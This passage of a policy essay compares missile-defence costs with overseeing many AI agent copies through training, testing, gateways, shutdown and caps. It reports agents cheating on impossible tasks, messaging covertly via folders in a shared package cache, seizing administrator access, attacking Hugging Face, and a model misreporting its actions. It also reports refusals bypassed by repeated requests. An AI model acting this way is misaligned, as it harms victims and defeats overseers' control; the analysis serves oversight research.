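Interceptors in orbit account for $743 billion of that, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. CBO assumed 7,800 of them, enough to engage ten missiles at once. They would orbit so low that air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so maintaining 7,800 for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Russia or China could still overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

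General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, gives a far lower estimate, $185 billion, but it covers ten years instead of 20. CBO suggests that the Pentagon may also be planning a smaller system, paying for parts of it from other budgets, or both. The Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). In November 2026 the Senate's defence appropriators noted the gap between the two figures and called for an independent estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

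Guetlein argues that outside analysts take the cost of an old system and "multiply it out", and that his programme doesn't work that way (NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)). Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors, and that it acknowledges it doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost. TWZ reports that General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, thinks American space companies can solve the technical problems and that the government has a duty to protect its citizens from growing threats.

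Supporters of interceptors in orbit have also claimed a cost advantage. In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who devised the model that Stein and colleagues use, argued that the interceptors would be cost-effective at the margin against the SS-18. But they assumed that the defender had 600 seconds. Stein and colleagues estimate that the missile's engines burn for 245 to 264 seconds. With that shorter time and a 30-second delay before firing, the defender would need six to seven times as many interceptors.

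The American Physical Society reports that the cost of reaching orbit has since fallen by a factor of 20, and that such reductions could make the whole system at least ten times cheaper. But CBO had already assumed very cheap launches, which made up less than 5% of the cost of its orbiting interceptors. Most further savings would have to come from the interceptors, which CBO priced at $22 million each. The lowest price Stein and colleagues found was $1.3 million, which they consider unlikely. Even at that price, the 780 interceptors CBO assumed for each attacking missile would cost about $1 billion, roughly 50 times the price of another missile.

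A much richer defender might accept that ratio against a country with only a few missiles. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the programme was prioritising defence against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The programme's first stage, planned for 2028, will mainly connect existing defences. MeriTalk reported that twelve companies have passed ground tests for orbiting interceptors and that flight tests are to begin in 2027, but that it is still unclear whether the final design will include the interceptors.

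### Correcting the model in training

An AI developer is in a much better position than a missile defender. The developer holds the weights on its own computers for months before release and can test them there, whereas a missile defender needs hundreds of interceptors in orbit to have one in the right place. If the developer changes the weights, every copy that loads them has the change.

A developer corrects a model by collecting examples of the bad behaviour and training the model to respond differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had started by looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks, so a developer might include such tasks in training and reward the model for reporting that it cannot solve them. After the attack, OpenAI planned changes to pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and to reinforcement learning, in which it practises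 tasks and receives rewards.

Training costs about the same however many copies later run, so the return on it grows with the number of copies. Suppose $5 million of training reduces the share of runs that go wrong from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and each bad run does $5,000 of damage. The training saves 50 cents per run on average and pays for itself after ten million runs.

Some evidence suggests that training can achieve a reduction of this size. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agents with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's runs produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as runs of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A flag is not proof of misbehaviour, and the number of flags would also fall if Astra's misbehaviour were harder for a monitor to recognise.

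Halving the rate helps less if a single bad run can cause a disaster. In the example, it lowers the chance of at least one bad run in 10,000 from 86% to 63%. With 100,000 runs, the chance is above 99.99% even after halving. OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, and at that pace the number of bad runs would return to its earlier level in about a month. The developer would have to keep lowering the rate as fast as the number of runs rises, or combine training with other measures.

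### Testing the model before release

The developer can also test a model and refuse to release it if it does badly. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

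Both faults would have made every customer's copies harder to monitor. An agent that goes beyond its instructions gives a monitor more to catch, and one that misreports its actions makes its transcript less reliable. By cancelling the release, OpenAI delayed its product but kept all those copies from ever running. The case also shows that a newer model can be worse than the one before, so the developer has to repeat the tests for each version.

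Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not make that decision. This matters for the MIRV comparison because a test stops the copies only if someone is willing to act on a bad result, and a company under more commercial pressure might release the same model.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in 1 task out of 100,000, there is a 58% chance that 54,000 simulated tasks will contain no cases of it, while a million real runs would produce about ten. These figures assume that the simulated tasks resemble the real ones, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.4 suggests that this is hard to achieve.

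Testing for behaviour that appears only among many copies costs far more than testing one copy alone. Suppose one copy in 100 misbehaves when working alone. The developer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, which costs about $6,000 at $20 per run. Now suppose that copies working alone are fine, but one group of 1,000 in every 100 starts cooperating on something harmful. The developer still needs 299 trials, but each trial takes 1,000 runs, so the total is 299,000 runs, or about $6 million. For this kind of misbehaviour, the cost of testing does depend on the number of copies. About 700 agents took part in the July attack and coordinated it on a message board, so no test of a single agent could have reproduced it.

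A test before release also comes too late if the developer has already run many copies of the model internally. Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. But some capability tests require running many copies, as ExploitGym did, so the developer still has to isolate and monitor them during testing.

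### A gateway that every copy has to use

An overseer can restrict all the copies without changing the model if they all have to use the same gateway, a program that handles their requests for tools, files and websites. If the overseer blocks a website at the gateway, no copy can reach it by that route. The gateway needs more computing power as copies are added, but the overseer writes the rule only once.

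Any mistake in the rule also applies to every copy. If a company completes a million runs a day, each worth $20, a rule that wrongly stops 1% of them costs it $200,000 a day. The overseer can reduce this loss by trying the rule on a few copies first, if the danger is not urgent.

The July attack also revealed that OpenAI's agents could message one another through Artifactory, the shared store from which they installed software packages. METR found that agents looking for a way to cheat noticed that they could see which packages others were fetching. They then sent messages by creating folders in the store's cache. This took only the permissions an agent needed to install packages, so limiting agents to the minimum permissions would not have prevented it.

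Giving each agent a separate store would have left OpenAI with thousands of stores to run and secure. A single gateway lets an overseer restrict all the copies at once, but it also connects copies that are supposed to be isolated. If one copy breaks into the gateway, it may be able to remove the restrictions on the rest. OpenAI's plans after the attack include network protections across its research systems and additional barriers around the places where agents run, so that one break-in does not give access to everything.

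### Withdrawing the model

The most complete measure is to stop running the model. A developer can shut down the computers running it, which stops every copy on them. Every copy needs the weights, so the developer can also encrypt the stored weights to prevent anyone without the key from using them to start new copies. OpenAI did both with the research model behind most of the July attack, announcing on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model (OpenAI, 2026).

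By then the attack had been over for two weeks. OpenAI did not catch the break-in as it happened (eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). Hugging Face detected it and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model was responsible when it announced the attack (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). A victim who does not know whose model is attacking cannot ask the developer to shut it down. Withdrawing the model prevented its copies from attacking again but did not limit the damage in July.

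OpenAI had 60 hours between the agents' first message and their first data from inside Hugging Face, roughly 750 times as long as a Hwasong-15 missile burns. In missile defence, taking 30 more seconds to decide can more than double the number of interceptors required. For OpenAI, taking an hour to examine the message board would have had almost no downside except the risk of letting the agents continue for that hour.

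A shut-off is cheap to carry out, but it also stops useful work, and the cost of that grows with the number of copies. If N runs a day are each worth w, stopping them for t days costs N·w·t. If p is the chance that the alarm is real and H is the harm that stopping would prevent, a shut-off is worthwhile when

p·H > N·w·t.

If a model does a million runs a day worth $20 each, shutting it off for a day costs $20 million. If only 1 alarm in 100 is real, the harm from a real incident has to exceed $2 billion to justify stopping every copy. The overseer would do better to stop only the copies involved, or restrict them at the gateway while it investigates.

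The research model was easy to withdraw because it had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, would have been harder to withdraw because it was already on sale.

OpenAI also kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold after its two-week pause. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements (OpenAI). Many other jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems. These included safety and alignment work, which OpenAI prioritized in the move, so a broad shut-off can also delay the research needed to correct the model.

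Stopping a model's copies does not undo what they have already done. Axios reported that in a separate test, another of OpenAI's internal models found that earlier agents had left behind material for creating security keys, and used it to give itself new administrator access. After a shut-off, the overseer still has to replace stolen passwords and keys and look for anything the copies left that another model could use.

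## What changes when the overseer does not set the number of copies?

OpenAI could withdraw its research model because it controlled the computers that ran it, whereas a missile defender does not control the enemy's warheads. How closely an AI overseer's position resembles the missile defender's depends on who starts the copies, who pays to monitor them and who can read their transcripts.

| Who runs the copies | Who sets the number | Who pays for monitoring | Who can read the transcripts |
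|---|---|---|---|
| A developer, for its own work | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Customers of a company that sells access | The customers, up to the seller's limits | The seller, which can pass on the cost | The seller and the customer |
| Agents that start other agents | The agents, up to any limit on their budget | Whoever runs the first agent | Whoever runs the first agent, unless the new agents run elsewhere |
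| Anyone with downloaded or stolen weights | Whoever has the weights | Nobody, so possible victims pay for other defences | Only the person running the copies |

### A developer's own agents

A developer can refuse to start a copy that it cannot monitor. If it has a budget of X, and each copy costs r to run and m to monitor, it can run

N = X / (r + m)

copies and monitor them all. With $1 million and copies that cost $20 each, it could run 50,000 without monitoring. If monitoring costs $2.50 per copy, it can run about 44,400. Even if monitoring costs $30, one and a half times as much as running the copy, it can run 20,000. A missile defender with a cost-exchange ratio of 1.5 has to outspend the attacker to keep up, but a developer with the same ratio just gets less work for its money.

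The number of human reviewers can also limit how many copies the developer runs. Once reviewers have as many flags as they can handle, the developer has to hire more reviewers or improve the monitor before adding copies.

Competition makes this rule harder to follow. At the 20% overhead that OpenAI estimates for its own agents, a rival with the same budget and no monitoring could run 20% more copies. But OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents about every month, and at that pace use grows by 20% in eight days. Stopping to investigate a problem can take longer than that, as when OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks. A developer's control over the number of copies is useful only if the developer is willing to stop them, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after finding the agents' message board.

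### Customers' copies

A company that sells access to a model doesn't decide how many copies its customers run, but they pay for each one. The seller can raise the price of a $20 run to $22.50 and spend the difference on monitoring. A missile defender has no such income when the attacker adds warheads.

The seller can also monitor use, ban customers and withdraw the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares closed models, whose weights stay private, with models that anyone can download. The seller could limit the number of copies per account too, but this works only if accounts are hard to get. Suppose the limit is 100 copies and a false account costs $10. Somebody who wants 10,000 copies needs 100 accounts, which adds only ten cents to the cost of each copy. If stricter identity checks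 raised the price of a false account to $5,000, they would add $50 per copy, more than the $20 needed to run one.

The seller may still see only part of what a customer is doing, because a customer can divide a harmful job among several companies' models and leave each company with a few innocent-looking transcripts. Even a complete transcript may not show whether the work is harmful, since an agent testing a network for weaknesses does much the same things whether or not the customer owns the network. Hospitals and law firms may also object to a seller reading confidential files. An automatic monitor that shows people only flagged passages would reduce this problem, but false alarms would still expose some private material.

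The seller also has less reason than a developer to pay for good monitoring if the victims of an attack are strangers. Making sellers liable for some of the damage would give them more reason, but it would probably also raise prices for customers who do nothing wrong.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent with a large job can split it up and start other agents to do the parts. If every agent starts b others, the total after g rounds is

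1 + b + b² + … + b^g.

With b = 3, one agent becomes 88,573 after ten rounds. If each round takes ten minutes, this happens in less than two hours, and a person has only decided to start the first agent.

Slower growth can also surprise an overseer. If each agent starts an average of b other agents and b is below one, the expected total settles at 1/(1 − b), which is 10 agents for b = 0.9 and 100 for b = 0.99. If b is above one, the number can keep growing until money or chips run out. A new model version that delegates only slightly more often could therefore produce many times as many copies.

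The overseer can prevent this without approving each new agent, by giving the first agent a budget that all its descendants must share. If running and monitoring each agent costs $22.50, a $20,000 budget allows at most 888 agents. The agents must not be able to change the program that enforces the budget. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of an internal service, and agents with that kind of control over a budgeting program could raise their own limit.

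New agents may also lack important instructions, because they get only what the agent that started them passes on. If each agent has a 95% chance of passing on a warning not to delete anything, the warning has about a 60% chance of being passed on ten times in a row. A rule at the gateway that all agents use would apply whether or not they passed on the warning.

The overseer loses its advantages if an agent starts other agents elsewhere, such as on a computer it has broken into or through an account it accessed with a stolen password. Those agents do not spend from the shared budget, and the overseer cannot read their transcripts. The agent would not need to steal its own weights, since it could download another model.

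### Downloaded and stolen models

When a model can be downloaded, the public's position is much closer to a missile defender's. Whoever has the weights decides how many copies to run, and the developer cannot see any of them. AISI notes that people can remove the safeguards and run copies "on private systems beyond monitoring", and that the developer cannot undo the release.

The remaining safeguards are often weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. GLM-5.2, another downloadable Chinese model, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

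Downloadable models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until a better downloadable model comes out, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November.

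The gap seems to be larger for hacking. In October the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had put the gap for the earlier GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

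During these months, defenders can use the better closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. Theft of a closed model would remove this delay. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who stole one of those could have a better model than any on public sale.

The attacker still has to pay for computing. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten thousand runs would cost $850,000, $460,000 or $11,900, though an attacker using their own hardware would pay a different amount. The cheaper models also achieved less. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11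 on average and DeepSeek did worse, even though nobody was defending the simulated network.

If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker pays an average of c/p for each break-in. With $46 runs that succeed 1% of the time, a break-in costs an average of $4,600. A defender who reduces the success rate to 0.1% raises that average to $46,000. But if the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, as Ryan Kidd estimated, the defender has to cut the success rate by another factor of ten every year to keep the price of a break-in the same.

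However, the defender's costs don't have to rise with the number of attacking copies. Fixing a software weakness stops every copy that relies on it, while an interceptor stops at most one warhead. Potential victims can also protect their own systems without reading the attackers' transcripts.

Defense is difficult because there are so many potential victims. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could use the same attack on anyone without the update. If 10,000 companies each needed an hour of staff time at $50 to install a fix, they would spend $500,000 in total, 500 times what the attack cost to develop. Automatic updates can avoid most of that expense, but users remain exposed until the update arrives.

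So the missile comparison fits downloadable models best, except that the defender's problem grows mainly with the number of targets, rather than with the number of weapons as it does with a MIRV.

### How states limited missiles and defences

The United States and the Soviet Union responded to the cost of missile defence by agreeing to build very little of it. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, they agreed not to defend their whole territory. Each could have up to 100 interceptors around its capital and another 100 at a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviets chose Moscow, and the Americans chose North Dakota.

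The treaty's preamble gives much the same reason as McNamara did in 1967: limiting defences would help to curb "the race in strategic offensive arms". According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the two governments also agreed not to build interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Defenders therefore could not put several warheads on one rocket, as attackers could.

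An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Both countries kept replacing single-warhead missiles with MIRVs, and by 1990 the United States had 8,210 warheads on its land- and submarine-based missiles and the Soviet Union had 9,416 (Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer (2021), in *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*).

START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Such missiles create an incentive to strike first, because one or two warheads can destroy a missile carrying up to ten while it is still in its silo. President George H. W. Bush called MIRVs "the most destabilizing strategic weapons" (Boese 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). The treaty would still have allowed up to 1,750 warheads on submarines.

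START II never took effect. The United States ratified it in 1996, and Russia did so in 2000 on condition that the Americans also approve a later protocol and several agreements about missile defence. Congress never voted on the whole package, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. A replacement treaty limited the total number of warheads but left out the ban on MIRVs.

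The ban had also been harder on Russia than on the United States, because Russia had a larger share of its warheads on land-based MIRVs. To match American forces, Russia would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles. Boese reported that dropping the ban made it easier and cheaper for Russia to keep the number of warheads the new treaty allowed.

The United States and Russia no longer have any binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons. The last treaty, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States had not responded to Russia's offer to keep observing its main limits informally (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads to the missiles it has already deployed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The US Air Force has said that it is ready to put several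 warheads on its land-based missiles if ordered, but some missiles would need new equipment to carry them, and it is unclear how long the work would take or what it would cost (The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*).

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)).

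### Could governments limit copies?

Limiting monitoring would make little sense for AI, because companies don't run more copies in response to it. The closest equivalent is a customer who switches to a downloadable model because a seller's monitor keeps blocking legitimate work, which is a reason to reduce false alarms, not to stop monitoring. Governments would do better to consider limiting the number of copies.

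Governments could cap how many copies anyone may run in parallel. Chips would be easier to count than copies, but if the cap applied to chips, a company could run more copies on each one, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile under the 1972 freeze on launchers. By Li and Bye's estimates, the same hardware could also run many more agents on a cheaper model.

One fast copy can do as much as several slow ones, so a company could get around a limit on the number of copies by running faster ones. A limit on tokens per day would be harder to get around, but any cap also restricts useful work. With a cap of 1,000 agents, OpenAI would have needed about 37 days instead of 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem, assuming the work could be spread over a longer time without loss. A cap on only unmonitored copies would do less harm, since a company could run as many copies as it could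 monitor.

Inspectors would have trouble enforcing either kind of cap. The ABM Treaty relied on each country's own means of observation, such as satellites, and prohibited interfering with them. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a data centre, but it can't show how many copies are running inside or whether anyone is monitoring them. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records, which might contain trade secrets and customers' private information.

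Governments could also require operators to register their agents, so that each carries an identifier linked to a responsible person or company. An agent that starts others could pass its identifier on to them. This might have helped Hugging Face, which did not know whose model was attacking it. Registration would probably cost little per agent, but criminals would not register, or would use stolen identifiers. Websites could turn away unregistered agents, but an agent can imitate a person using a browser. To keep such agents out, a website might have to check the identity of every human visitor, which would considerably reduce visitors' privacy.

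A third approach is to make monitoring a condition of renting large amounts of computing power. The companies that rent out chips already know who their customers are and how much computing each one uses. If monitoring adds 20%, a $1 million job would cost $1.2 million, and honest customers would pay most of the total added cost. The chip companies would also have to read their customers' transcripts or trust customers to run the monitor properly. Attackers could divide their work among several companies, rent chips in a country without the rule or buy their own.

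Small attackers might not need to rent anything. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year or less. But someone with one such chip can run only a few copies at a time, so the rule could still make very large groups of copies harder to assemble. It would do much less against an attack that needs only one capable copy.

A treaty among a few governments would also not bind everyone who already has the weights. The developer has the most control before it publishes them, when it can test the model and decide not to release it. But AISI notes that downloadable models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and do safety research that requires access to the weights. A developer could publish models that lack dangerous abilities and sell monitored access to the others, as long as it can keep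 their weights from being stolen.
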